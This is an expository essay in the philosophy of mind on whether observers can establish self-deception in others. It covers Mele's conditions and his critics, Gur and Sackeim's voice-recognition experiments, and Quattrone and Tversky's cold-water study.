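# Attributing self-deception from outside: the conditions and whether an observer can establish them

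## What it means to say that someone is self-deceived

Self-deception is, roughly, holding a false belief because a desire or emotion has distorted how one treats the evidence. Common examples are parents who are sure that their child is not using drugs and patients who are sure that they are not seriously ill. In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1997) describes a man named Sam, who has believed for many years that his wife, Sally, would never have an affair. For most of that time Sam had good reason to believe this. Sally obviously adored him, showed no sexual interest in other men, condemned adultery, and was secure and happy in her family life. But now she comes home late from work about two nights a week and often finds excuses to leave the house alone after dinner. A close friend has also told Sam that Sally has been out with a Mr. Jones at a theater and a local lounge.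 Sam still believes that she would never have an affair, but she is having one with Jones.

Mele describes how Sam could do this without intending to deceive himself. Sam may reason that a woman having an affair would hide it, and so take Sally's public outings with Jones as evidence that she is faithful. He may ask Sally to explain her absences, or suggest an innocent explanation for her to confirm. He may even start an inquiry he believes is impartial but, because he so wants her to be faithful, find obscure evidence that she is and miss obvious evidence that she isn't. Mele adds that the evidence against Sally must be strong enough to give people reason to call Sam self-deceived, but not so strong that he could not keep believing she is faithful.

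Let p be the proposition that Sally is not having an affair, and not-p the proposition that she is. To believe p is to take it to be the case, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), does not require thinking about it. Sam believes p even while he is brushing his teeth. He does not have to be certain, either. Mele suggests that readers who prefer to think in degrees of confidence, from 0 to 1, take "Sam believes p" to mean that his confidence in p is above 0.5. A person who believes p also typically acts in ways that would satisfy his desires if p were true, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, and takes p for granted when he reasons about other things. For example, Sam books a summer holiday for two and does not hire a detective.

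Evidence is whatever bears on whether p is true. Sam's evidence includes the late nights and the friend's report, but also the years of evident devotion. Warrant is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition, so one can ask whether all of Sam's evidence, taken together, supports p more than not-p or the reverse. Motivation covers desires and emotions, and when one of these distorts how a person gathers or weighs evidence, the distortion is a motivational bias. Sam's motive is that he wants p to be true, but self-deception does not require that motive. Mele (2006), in *Self-Deception and Delusions*, also counts as self-deceived an insecure, jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful, though he does not want her to be.

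Sam's friends mostly have to go on what he tells them. A sincere statement that p is an avowal, which may or may not express a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in her biology class but never looks at her test results, rushes off when her teacher tries to discuss her grades, and ignores an email about her performance that she dreads reading. Some philosophers conclude that Ellen knows the truth, whatever she avows. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people who sincerely affirm the intellectual equality of the races yet often act and react as if they did not believe it. He thinks they are somewhere between believing and not believing it. So when Sam sincerely says that Sally would never do such a thing, his friends have evidence that he believes it, but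 the evidence is not conclusive.

### Errors, lies, wishes and delusions

Self-deception takes more than a false belief. Mele's entry *Self-deception* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who innocently misreads an encyclopedia article and comes to believe something false. He has caused his own mistake, but he isn't self-deceived, Mele argues, because motivation played no part in it. If he had badly wanted the article to say what he took it to say, he might count as self-deceived. An observer might not be able to tell the two misreadings apart.

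Lying differs from self-deception in what the speaker believes. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines, a liar tells another person something he believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. Sam, by contrast, believes what he tells his friends about Sally, though it is false, so he is not lying to them.

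Wishful thinking is closer to self-deception, and philosophers disagree about how the two differ. Suppose a woman has planned a picnic for Saturday and assumes, without checking the forecast, that it will be dry. It rains. A wish produced her false belief, much as one sustained Sam's, but she had no evidence against it. Mele suggests that if wishful thinking is a kind of believing at all, wishful thinkers may encounter weaker contrary evidence than self-deceivers do. Other philosophers hold that self-deceivers recognize the contrary evidence and wishful thinkers do not, or that self-deception is intentional and wishful thinking is not. On Mele's suggestion, the difference is a matter of degree, and an observer has to judge how strong Sam's contrary evidence was to decide which description fits.

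Clinical delusions resist evidence more strongly than ordinary self-deception does. People with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse or another relative. Mele considers one such man, Carl, whose brain injury has apparently deprived him of his normal emotional response to his wife's face. Carl therefore has a very strange experience, and he may also lack the ordinary ability to step back and doubt it, but there is no good reason to think that a wish biases how he weighs the evidence. Mele distinguishes an emotional change that gives a person odd data from an emotion that biases how he treats the data.

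Delusion and self-deception can still occur in the same person. Mele also discusses B. X., a man with a severe head injury whose partner left him. He later insisted for months that she was still his faithful lover, and even that they had married. When asked why there were no wedding photographs, he set his communicator to repeat "just because." Only a serious cognitive deficit could account for a belief so far from reality, but B. X. may also have sustained it by turning his attention away from evidence against it. Mele allows that, if so, he may have been self-deceived in continuing to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) reports no consensus on how far the two categories overlap.

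### Deceiving oneself as one deceives another

The word "self-deception" suggests that people deceive themselves as they deceive others, which is rather unlike Sam's case. Suppose Sally tells Sam that she is working late when she is with Jones. She knows the truth and intends him to believe something false. Philosophers have traditionally modeled self-deception on this kind of case, with one person in both roles. On that model, Sam knows, or at least truly believes, that Sally is having an affair, and he intentionally gets himself to believe that she is not. The model is attractive because it separates self-deception from mere error, since the false belief is no accident, and helps explain why people hold self-deceivers responsible.

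It also requires Sam to hold contradictory beliefs, since he believes not-p as deceiver and p as deceived. The claim that a self-deceiver must believe both at the same time is the dual-belief requirement. It leads to what Mele calls the static puzzle, because many philosophers think that nobody can be in such a state. Believing that Sally is faithful seems to rule out believing that she is not. The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted the requirement and answered the puzzle with a distinction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* sets out. Believing p and also believing not-p differs from believing the single proposition "p and not-p." A person might do the former without the latter, provided that something in the mind kept the two beliefs apart. Such a mind would not be wholly integrated, and Davidson himself compared it to a brain after a lobotomy,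 perhaps a self-inflicted one.

Mele's dynamic puzzle is how Sam could ever get into this state. Sally's excuse works only as long as Sam does not see through it. When the deceiver and the victim are the same person, the victim knows the plan from the start. It is hard to see how Sam could deceive himself without a strategy, but if he has one, knowing it should spoil it.

People with bad memories can get around this. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who has fooled his friends by forging entries in their diaries. Ike writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day, knowing that this is false and counting on forgetting it. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Ike has deceived himself on purpose without ever having to hold both beliefs at once. But few people would think of him as a typical self-deceiver, and Sam has not done anything like this.

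A minority of philosophers have concluded from the puzzles that self-deception is impossible, but Mele concludes that the model is wrong. In one standard sense, to deceive someone is just to cause them to believe something false, and people do that without meaning to. Mele once deceived his son in this sense by telling him that the son's keys were on the desk, which Mele wrongly believed. Similarly, Sam deceives himself if his own biased handling of the evidence produces or sustains his false belief. He need not ever have believed that Sally was unfaithful or intended to mislead himself about it. Mele claims that cases like Sam's give no reason to suppose that there are contradictory beliefs or hidden intentions, not that such things are impossible.

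That dispute affects how much an observer would have to discover. On the older model, Sam's friend would need to find a second belief that Sam does not admit to, and an intention behind the first, to establish that Sam is self-deceived. On Mele's account, the friend needs neither, but he still has to find a false belief and a bias that explains it.

### Being self-deceived and being entitled to say so

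Mele offers conditions that are jointly sufficient for self-deception, meaning that together they guarantee it. A necessary condition is one that self-deception cannot occur without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates the difference with the claim that if Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk. If that claim is true, being an elephant is sufficient for her having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for her being an elephant. For Sam to be self-deceived in believing p, p must be false, because of what "deceived" means. But the falsity of p is far from sufficient, as the misread encyclopedia shows.

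Conditions are jointly sufficient for self-deception when together they guarantee it, even if none does so alone. If Sam meets all of them, he is self-deceived. He may still be self-deceived if he fails one, unless that condition is also necessary.

Such conditions concern what makes Sam self-deceived, which is different from what entitles his friend to call him self-deceived. The word "if" tends to blur the two. The same entry on conditions gives the example "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar." This could be true because Solange's contributions make any seminar good. It could also be true because she can tell which seminars will be good and goes to those, perhaps without speaking. In that case her presence is a reason to think the seminar was good, but it did nothing to make it good. Sam's biased weighing of the evidence is like Solange's contributions, since it is part of what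 his self-deception consists in. If he changes the subject whenever Jones's name comes up, that is like her silent attendance. It is a sign of self-deception, but Sam might do the same because he finds gossip distasteful.

Mele has proposed a test that also relies on signs. People of similar education and intelligence to Sam, with no stake in whether Sally is faithful, are given the evidence readily available to him and reflect on it at least as much as he did. If those who conclude that she is having an affair significantly outnumber those who conclude that she is not, that is evidence, but not proof, that motivation or emotion biased Sam. A panel would probably reject by a wide margin Carl's belief that his wife is an impostor, yet a cognitive deficit may explain that belief, with no desire playing a part.

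Readers of the story of Sam and Sally can easily overlook the difference between the facts and the grounds for asserting them, because Mele tells them that Sam is wrong. The friend who brought the news about the theater and the lounge has only his evidence. Suppose that Sally and Jones were really planning a surprise party for Sam's fiftieth birthday, and that everything the friend knew stayed the same. Sam's belief would then be true, so he would not be self-deceived in holding it. A friend who said that Sam was self-deceived would be mistaken, even though the same evidence would have led him to the right answer in the original story.

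The friend's judgment, right or wrong, is an attribution of self-deception. In *Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments*, the psychologist Edward Johnson (1997) accepts Mele's account of what self-deception is, but argues that observers do not or cannot have the knowledge needed to apply its conditions to actual people. He concludes that no one can attribute self-deception with certainty and that the attributions people do make may frequently be wrong.

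## Mele's jointly sufficient conditions

Johnson aimed his argument at a particular set of conditions, which Mele published in 1997 and repeated in his book *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001). They concern a person, S, who comes to believe a proposition p. S enters self-deception in acquiring this belief if:

1. The belief in p that S acquires is false.
2. S treats data that bear on whether p is true, or that at least seem to, in a motivationally biased way.
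3. That treatment is a nondeviant cause of S's coming to believe p.
4. The data S has at the time provide greater warrant for not-p than for p.

For short, these are the falsity, bias, causal and warrant conditions. As worded, they do not fit Sam, who acquired his belief in Sally's fidelity years ago on good evidence and went wrong only in keeping it. Mele allows that people can enter self-deception by retaining a belief, but he focuses on acquisition because most of the literature does. To apply the conditions to Sam, we replace "acquires" with "keeps."

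Mele claims only that his four conditions are jointly sufficient for self-deception, not that they are necessary. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, Mele (2012) notes that he has never offered a full analysis of self-deception. The closest he has come is a stronger claim, which he calls a proto-analysis: people enter self-deception in acquiring a belief if and only if the belief is false and they acquire it in "a suitably biased way." He leaves it to others to settle what kind of bias is suitable, how much of it is needed, and by what causal route it must work.

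### What each condition requires

Mele calls the falsity condition a purely lexical point, since it follows from the meaning of "deceived." The condition has no bearing on how self-deception comes about, and the wishful reasoning that leads one person to a falsehood may lead another to an improbable truth. Mele compares a case in which Ann tries hard to make Alan believe something she thinks is false, and feeds him false clues, but it turns out to be true. She has deceived Alan *into* believing it, because she used falsehoods, but he is not deceived *in* believing it. Similarly, a man whose wishful reasoning leads him to a true conclusion may have deceived himself along the way, but he is not self-deceived in believing the conclusion.

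In the bias condition, "treats" includes what S looks for, what he notices and dwells on, and how he interprets what he finds. The data need only seem relevant, so the condition can cover a gambler who badly wants his horse to win and sees good omens everywhere, although omens have no bearing on the race.

Bias also has to be measured against a standard. In a commentary published with Mele's 1997 article, the psychologist James Friedrich suggested that people test ideas mainly to avoid mistakes with serious consequences and only secondarily to find the truth. If so, motivation affects nearly all thinking, and nearly everyone might seem to meet the bias condition. Mele answers that one can still measure bias against an idealized inquiry that aims only at truth, and that bias comes in degrees. Giving a loved one the benefit of the doubt, within reason, is a smaller departure from that ideal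 than Sam's. It remains open how large a departure must be before it can amount to self-deception.

The causal condition excludes freak chains of events. Suppose a father's wishful rereading of his son's school reports makes him miss his train, and on the next one a stranger mistakes him for someone else and tells him that his son has won a prize. The biased reading caused the father's false belief, but not in the way that wishful reading normally causes beliefs. Mele says that specifying exactly what makes a causal route nondeviant is a difficult technical task, and in the article he relies on examples of normal routes instead.

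The warrant condition requires that S believe against the weight of his own evidence, whether or not he knows he is doing so. Mele concedes that people can legitimately disagree about which side someone's evidence supports, or whether it supports both equally.

Mele does not think this condition is necessary. A person's desire may lead him to collect one-sided evidence that really does favor p, even though much better evidence for not-p was within easy reach. Mele thinks it natural to call such a person self-deceived. Davidson and some other philosophers require a condition of this kind, and Mele is happy to include it in a list of conditions meant only to be jointly sufficient. His list also leaves out the case of someone whose data favor p without his noticing it, and who believes p only because he wants to, so that his belief is biased but does not go against his evidence.

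### Four routes from a desire to a belief

Mele describes four ways that wanting p to be true can help make a person believe it. He does not claim the list is complete, and a single case often involves several of them, as Sam's does.

In negative misinterpretation, a person fails to count something as evidence against p, or as strong evidence against it, when he would easily have done so without the desire that p. Mele's example is an academic, called Don in 1997 and Rex in 2012, who has just had a paper rejected by a journal. Rex hopes that the rejection was unwarranted. He reads the referees' comments, decides that they misunderstood two important but complex points, and concludes that their objections do not justify the decision. A few days later, he rereads the paper and the comments more impartially and sees clearly that the referees were right. The second reading is a useful but imperfect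 comparison. The person and the documents are the same and the hope has faded, but people also understand criticism better the second time they read it.

Rex saw the referees' comments as something he had to answer. Positive misinterpretation goes further, because the person takes evidence against p as evidence for it. Sid is very fond of Roz, a college classmate, and wants her to love him. When she turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get so that he will keep pursuing her and prove his love. Each refusal therefore makes him more confident that she loves him.

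Someone may also engage in selective attention, interpreting each piece of evidence correctly but spending little time on the unwelcome pieces. Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father died recently, wants to have been his favorite child. She finds it comforting to dwell on photographs and memories in which she has his affection, and painful to dwell on those in which one of her brothers has it. She therefore keeps to the comforting ones and comes to believe that she was his favorite. In fact he much preferred her brothers' company, and the family albums contain ample evidence of this.

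Beth may linger over the pictures on purpose, but Mele denies that this makes her self-deception intentional. He gives the example of a man who starts an electrical fire by flipping a light switch. The man flips the switch intentionally, but he does not start the fire intentionally, because he is not aiming at a fire. Similarly, Beth is aiming at comfort, and her false belief results from what she does but need not be her goal.

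Selective evidence-gathering affects which evidence a person has. Betty, a political campaign staffer, greatly admires her candidate. She has heard rumors from the opposition that he is sexist, and she hopes he isn't. She scours his voting record for signs of sound views on gender and asks people in her own campaign office how he behaves. The candidate is sexist, and there is obvious, weighty evidence of it, but Betty may miss that evidence while finding weaker and less accessible evidence in his favor. Mele describes this as hypersensitivity to evidence on one side and some blindness to evidence on the other. He counts Betty as self-deceived even if the evidence she ends up with does not point to sexism, so he does not treat the warrant condition as necessary.

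Beth looks at the happy photographs because looking at them is pleasant. But misreading a referee's report is not pleasant in itself, so Rex's hope must affect him in some other way. Mele's explanation starts from biases that need no motivation. People notice and remember vivid information more than dull information. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they may think that more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, because words are easier to search for by their first letter. And when they test a hypothesis, they look for confirming instances more than for disconfirming ones. A desire can trigger any of these biases. Rex's hope makes "the referees misunderstood me" the hypothesis that occurs to him, and the ordinary habit of looking for confirmation then explains much of his misreading. In support, Mele cites psychological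 experiments on motivated reasoning, including one in which women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than others by a warning about it.

Some philosophers think this explanation leaves out the self-deceiver's awareness that the evidence favors not-p. Davidson held that without this awareness, self-deceivers would have no reason to distort their evidence. Mele replies that this treats self-deception as a planned action, with a goal and a chosen means. Evidence that one's spouse is having an affair can threaten even a person who has not judged it stronger than the evidence against an affair.

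Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, makes a weaker version of Davidson's point. Porcher says that merely wanting his own paper to be accepted would not make him avoid evidence that it won't be. He would also need to have registered, somewhere in his mind, that it might be rejected. This seems right about avoidance, because people don't avoid what they have no inkling of. It is less convincing about misinterpretation, because Sid could read Roz's refusals hopefully without sensing that she does not love him. Wanting her love and habitually looking for confirmation could be enough.

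### The costs of being wrong

Psychologists have proposed a more exact account of how a desire can bias an inquiry. Mele, who defends a qualified version, calls it the FTL theory after Friedrich, Trope and Liberman, whose articles he drew on. Lynch (2022) gives it a more descriptive name in the title of *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*. According to the theory, people testing hypotheses in everyday life are mainly trying to avoid errors with serious consequences.

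The cost of a false belief is the harm, including missed opportunities, that a person could reasonably expect from holding it, given his desires and his other beliefs. He need not calculate it. These costs help to set two thresholds. The acceptance threshold is the lowest confidence in a hypothesis at which he comes to believe it and stops testing. The rejection threshold is the lowest confidence in its falsity at which he comes to disbelieve it and stops testing. The more averse he is to believing a hypothesis wrongly, the higher his acceptance threshold for it. Both thresholds also depend on how much time and effort it would take to get more information.

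In an invented example of unequal thresholds, Helen wonders whether her husband is faithful. She thinks that wrongly suspecting him would be a disaster but wrongly trusting him would be bearable, so she concludes that he is faithful at a confidence of 0.7 but that he is unfaithful only at 0.95. If she starts at even odds, reaching 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3) takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely if he is faithful as if he isn't, while reaching 0.95 (19 to 1) takes evidence 19 times as likely if he is unfaithful as if he isn't. Evidence nine times as likely if he is unfaithful would raise her confidence that he is unfaithful to 0.9, and she would still be undecided. A friend with the same starting odds and evidence who used 0.7 for both conclusions would conclude that he was unfaithful.

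So far Helen is only slow to believe the worst, and self-deception requires a false belief. She can form one by ending her inquiry early. Suppose that her husband is having an affair. She first considers a tender anniversary letter, which is 2.5 times as likely to come from a faithful husband as from an unfaithful one. Her confidence in his fidelity rises to about 0.71, so she believes that he is faithful and inquires no further. There is also a hotel bill, which is nine times as likely if he is having an affair. If she had weighed the two together, as independent pieces of evidence, her confidence would have been about 0.22. If Helen has already seen the bill but never thought about it, her data favor an affair and she meets the warrant condition. If it is in a drawer that she has not opened, her data favor fidelity, and she is in Betty's position.

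In Mele's view, aversion to an error also affects how people search for evidence. Someone who dreads wrongly believing not-p may look mainly for evidence of p, pay more attention to it, and read neutral facts as supporting p. He need not think of this as a way to avoid the error. Mele uses the same idea to explain why people deceive themselves at some times and not others. While Don was revising his paper, he may have wanted it to be ready as much as he later wanted the rejection to be unfair, but he kept looking for objections for another week. Submitting a paper too soon is a serious mistake, and Don may have strongly wanted to avoid it. After the journal rejected the paper, he may have cared much less about avoiding the mistake of wrongly thinking the referees were mistaken.

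### Believing what one does not want to be true

Sam, Rex, Sid, Beth and Betty all believe something they want to be true. Mele calls such cases straight. In twisted cases, self-deceived people believe something they want to be false, so simple wishful thinking does not explain their belief. An example is a jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful.

The theory about error costs offers an explanation, since for some insecure people wrongly trusting a spouse may be the worse mistake. If Helen's thresholds are reversed, a husband will believe in his wife's infidelity at 0.7 and in her fidelity only at 0.95. An unfamiliar number on her phone may convince him, while months of ordinary affection leave him unsure. Mele draws on the psychologists Don Sharpsteen and Lee Kirkpatrick, who interpret jealousy as a mechanism for maintaining close relationships that is triggered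 by the threat of separation. A husband who strongly wants to keep his wife may have more to lose by overlooking a real rival, and so doing nothing to protect the marriage, than by suspecting an imaginary one. He therefore has a motive for treating the evidence in a biased way, even though he does not want the belief to be true.

Mele also likes a simpler explanation from Tim Dalgleish, another commentator on the 1997 article. Dalgleish suggests that jealousy may contribute directly to the ordinary biases by making signs of infidelity stand out, much as a desire makes welcome signs stand out. The two explanations are compatible, and both allow a jealous husband to meet the bias condition, which does not specify the direction in which motivation must bias belief.

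Lynch uses one of Mele's cases to set out two objections to the theory about costs. Gordon works for the CIA and is suspected of being a double agent. His parents and his colleagues have roughly the same evidence, and none of them wants him to be guilty. His parents risk little by wrongly believing that he is innocent, but wrongly believing that he is guilty may damage their relationship with him and cause them great distress. His colleagues could be in danger if they wrongly trust him. So the parents lean toward believing he is innocent, and the colleagues toward believing he is guilty. Mele does not claim that either group is self-deceived, and they could not both be, since they believe opposite things.

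Lynch points out that believing Gordon is guilty would distress his parents whether or not he is, so their distress would not be a result of being mistaken. This is a fair criticism of the theory's claim to explain straight and twisted cases in the same way. Someone who resists a belief because it hurts is trying to avoid the belief rather than an error. But that is still a motivational bias, so the criticism doesn't affect whether the parents meet Mele's bias condition.

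Lynch's main objection is that the colleagues may think Gordon is probably innocent but treat him as guilty to be safe. Philosophers call this acceptance and distinguish it from belief. Lynch borrows an example from Michael Bratman. A man planning a construction project assumes that every contractor will charge the highest price in the estimated range, because running out of money halfway would be ruinous. He would reason differently if someone offered him a bet on the actual total. Lynch argues that the theory explains what people accept, and that if self-deception is a matter of belief, the theory probably does not explain it at all.

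When Helen is 0.9 confident that her husband is unfaithful, she has not crossed her threshold, but she already believes it on the shorthand that equates belief with confidence above 0.5. The theory plausibly explains when people close a question, but it is less clear whether closing a question is the same as coming to believe the answer. If Lynch is right, Mele loses an explanation of twisted cases but none of his conditions, because the bias condition does not depend on any particular theory of how the bias works. But an observer would also have to consider that a husband who checks his wife's phone every night may only be guarding against the possibility that she is unfaithful, without believing it.

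Mele's conditions are only sufficient for self-deception, so they cannot exclude any case. A jealous husband who failed to meet them might still be self-deceived. This counts against Echano's (2019) claim, in *Self-Deception in Belief Acquistion*, that Mele's formulations exclude twisted cases altogether.

### Three cases against the four conditions

A counterexample to the sufficiency of Mele's four conditions would be someone who meets all of them but is not self-deceived. Robert Audi, commenting on Mele's article, proposed a man who wants to believe that a plane crash was due to mechanical failure. He looks for people who think so, hoping to get one-sided evidence. But one of the people he talks to, Eva, believes there was a bomb, and she convinces him with a good argument. The cause was in fact mechanical failure, and his evidence as a whole favors that explanation, although the evidence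 is complicated and hard to interpret. The man's belief in the bomb is false and goes against his evidence, and his biased search led him to it. Yet he seems to have made the kind of honest mistake that a highly rational person could make.

Mele replies that the route is deviant because biased searches don't normally lead people to a belief by exposing them to good arguments for the opposite of what they hoped to hear. This is convincing in Eva's case, but Mele has no general account of deviance, so he has to compare each route with those he considers normal. Audi also suggests a version without Eva, in which part of the man's own data persuades him that there was a bomb. That route is more direct and so harder to call deviant without a rule. One possible rule is that the bias must favor the belief it leads to. This would exclude both versions, since the man's bias favored mechanical failure.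 But an observer would have to know a lot about the man's inquiry to apply the rule. Someone who knew only of his strong wishes, his slanted search and his mistaken conclusion could easily take him for a self-deceiver.

Michael Losonsky thinks that Mele's conditions fail to separate self-deception from prejudice. He imagines racist historians who select their evidence because they want their theses to be true. Their belief that some races are inferior is false, biased and contrary to their evidence, but they simply ignore that evidence and feel no inner conflict. To Losonsky they seem quite different from parents who refuse to believe that their child is a drug addict. The parents' evidence gives them nagging doubts or leads them to go over the same reassuring arguments again and again, and afterward they may say that they knew all along.

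Other philosophers also require some kind of tension. Kent Bach holds that a betrayed husband with a biased belief that his wife is faithful counts as self-deceived only if he has to keep pushing away the thought that she isn't. Mike Martin thinks self-deceivers typically suspect the truth while believing the opposite.

Mele agrees that many people who meet his conditions may feel such tension, but he denies that they must. In his view, Don is self-deceived about his paper even if he never has any doubt, and so is a bigot who is entirely at ease. Porcher rightly complains that Mele gives no separate argument for this, but Mele's critics also rely on verdicts about cases. Mele finds it natural to call the untroubled Don self-deceived, while Losonsky finds it natural to call the untroubled historians merely prejudiced. More facts about Don or the historians would not settle the matter, because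 the two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which cases count as self-deception. They therefore also disagree about whether a friend who calls Don self-deceived needs to find any sign of doubt.

In the third case, described by Dion Scott-Kakures, a hungry cat hears a noise, mistakes it for the sound of food being shaken into her bowl, and runs into the room it came from. If cats have beliefs, she falsely believes that food is available, and her hunger has biased how she interpreted the noise. Few people would call her self-deceived. Mele replies that by "treats data" he meant the kinds of thing that Rex, Sid, Beth and Betty do, not simple misperception. But he accepts that if the phrase ordinarily covers what the cat does, he should change the wording or add a condition.

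Scott-Kakures suggests that self-deception requires reflective, critical reasoning and a mistake about what is guiding it. The self-deceiver believes that she is following the evidence when her desires are steering the inquiry. This condition excludes the cat, who has no view about what is guiding her. Scott-Kakures also wants it to exclude people who leap to a biased conclusion without reflecting.

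### The two conditions added in 2012

Mele responded to these disputes in 2012 by adding two conditions to the original four:

5. S consciously believes, at the time, that not-p has a significant chance of being true.
6. S comes to believe p through "reflective, critical reasoning," and is wrong to regard that reasoning as properly directed.

The fifth condition, on doubt, supplies some of the tension that Losonsky and Martin wanted. It is compatible with believing p, since someone who believes p with a confidence of 0.7 can also believe that not-p has a 0.3 chance of being true. The sixth condition, on reasoning, comes from Scott-Kakures and prevents the cat from counting as self-deceived.

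Mele still thinks that Rex is self-deceived even if Rex has no doubts, and he does not claim that either addition is necessary. A longer list of jointly sufficient conditions covers fewer people, and fewer philosophers will object to it. With the two additions, the conditions no longer guarantee that Rex is self-deceived if he has no doubts, but they do not imply that he isn't.

Porcher argues that a conscious belief in a significant chance of not-p cannot explain how conflicted self-deceivers often are. He discusses Dr. Androvna, a cancer specialist invented by the philosopher Amélie Rorty. Androvna ignores and misdescribes her own symptoms, which any premedical student would recognize as signs of late-stage cancer, and she deflects her friends' questions. Yet she is drawing up a detailed will and has begun writing effusive letters to distant friends and relatives, hinting at farewell and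 urging them to visit soon. Mele explains her behavior by saying that she believes she doesn't have cancer but also believes there is a significant chance she does.

Porcher takes this to mean that her confidence in being healthy stays between 0.5 and 1. He thinks the will and the letters show that it sometimes falls lower. If it moves across the whole range from 0 to 1, then on some days she believes she is healthy and on others she doesn't, and attributing the belief to her no longer helps to explain or predict what she does. He concludes that it is inaccurate to describe her as believing either proposition.

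The example does not quite support this. A 0.3 chance of dying within months is a very good reason to make a will, and perhaps to write the letters. Porcher's argument would be stronger for a patient whose behavior made sense only if the diagnosis were certain, such as one who gave away everything she owned. Still, the example shows how little behavior may reveal about the exact state the doubt condition requires. Androvna's friends could see the letters and not know whether she believed she was healthy but had doubts, believed she was dying, or was somewhere in between.

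Each added condition gives an observer another inner state to establish. To show that Rex meets all six conditions, a colleague has to show, besides the original four, that Rex consciously thought the referees might well be right, and that he reasoned his way to his conclusion while wrongly believing that the evidence was guiding him. Rex's own account would be of limited help in showing that this belief was wrong, because if he meets the reasoning condition, he will sincerely say that he was only following the evidence. Even if the colleague finds that Rex had no doubts, he can't conclude that Rex was not self-deceived.

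## Other accounts and what they ask an observer to find

On Mele's account, Sam's friend does not have to show that Sam secretly knows about the affair. The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim think that self-deception requires something like this. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, give four conditions that they consider both necessary and sufficient:

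1. The person holds two contradictory beliefs, p and not-p.
2. He holds them at the same time.
3. He is not aware of holding one of them.
4. A motivated act determines which belief he is aware of and which he isn't.

Because these conditions are supposed to be necessary, a friend who could show that Sam has only one belief about Sally could conclude that Sam is not self-deceived. Mele's list never allows that conclusion. The four conditions also do not mention Sam's evidence or whether p is false. They do not need to mention falsity, because anyone who believes both p and not-p is wrong about one of them. The friend could therefore, in principle, establish all four without knowing whether Sally is having an affair. But he would have to find a belief that Sam does not know he has and would sincerely deny having.

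### Looking for a hidden belief

Gur and Sackeim looked for such beliefs by playing recorded voices to 60 undergraduates and asking whose they were. They also measured bodily responses such as the galvanic skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Some students failed to identify their own voices but showed the responses that normally go with recognizing them. Gur and Sackeim took a student's answer as evidence of one belief and the simultaneous bodily response as evidence of the contradictory belief. Other measures indicated that the students did not know they had made mistakes, and correlations suggested that the mistakes were motivated.

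In a second experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, Gur and Sackeim first gave the students an experience of success or failure. As they had predicted, the students who had failed made more mistakes about their own voices, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's.

Mele doubts that the bodily responses show a belief at all. A person's body may react to his own voice before he has taken in enough to believe, even unconsciously, that the voice is his. Even if the response does show a belief, it may not be the belief that the voice is his own. The psychologists W. Douglas and K. Gibbins repeated the experiment with voices of people the subjects knew and got similar results. A student may therefore believe that the voice is familiar but not his own, and these beliefs are consistent, since both would be true of his sister's voice.

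Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, report that Gur and Sackeim defended their interpretation by pointing to the studies that varied the subjects' motives. The point is fair, because familiarity alone does not explain why failure would make students worse at recognizing themselves. But a student who has just failed may only need more evidence before he accepts that an unflattering recording is of him. That would be a motivational bias of the kind Mele describes, with no second belief. So the second experiment is good evidence of a motive but much weaker evidence of a contradictory belief.

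In their commentary on Mele's article, Gur and Sackeim reply that he seems to accept only people's own reports as evidence of what they believe. If only such reports counted, no experiment could reveal a belief that a person cannot report, and decades of research on lie detection would rest on a mistake. Mele answers that actions and physiological tests can be evidence of belief, and that he objects only to these particular tests and the inferences from them.

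The comparison with lie detection is also of limited help. An examiner who questions a suspected thief can usually assume that the man knows whether he took the money, and uses the bodily response to judge whether he is hiding what he knows. In the voice experiment, the dispute is over whether the student has the relevant belief at all. The evidence would be better if the student also acted on the belief, for example by betting that the voice was his while giving some other reason for the bet.

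Gur and Sackeim also have an argument that does not depend on voices. They ask how a narcissist could know when to stop thinking about signs of failure unless he recognized where his thoughts were leading. Like Porcher's point about avoidance, this requires only an inkling of failure, which is less than a belief.

They also say that outside tightly controlled experiments, nobody has a valid method of detecting self-deception, whether on their definition or on weaker ones. They use this against Mele's claim that cases with two contradictory beliefs are exceptional, if they exist at all, arguing that nobody is in a position to count them. But it also means that Sam's friend could not apply their definition to Sam with any confidence.

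### The cold-water experiment

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people will produce a sign of good health even when producing it does nothing for their health. They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. They told some that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told others that such people tolerate it less well. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told went with a long life.

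Most of the students denied that they had tried to change their tolerance. Quattrone and Tversky, who adopted Gur and Sackeim's definition, concluded that many of them believed they had not tried but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. On this view, the students were unaware of the second belief because they wanted to accept the good news about their health.

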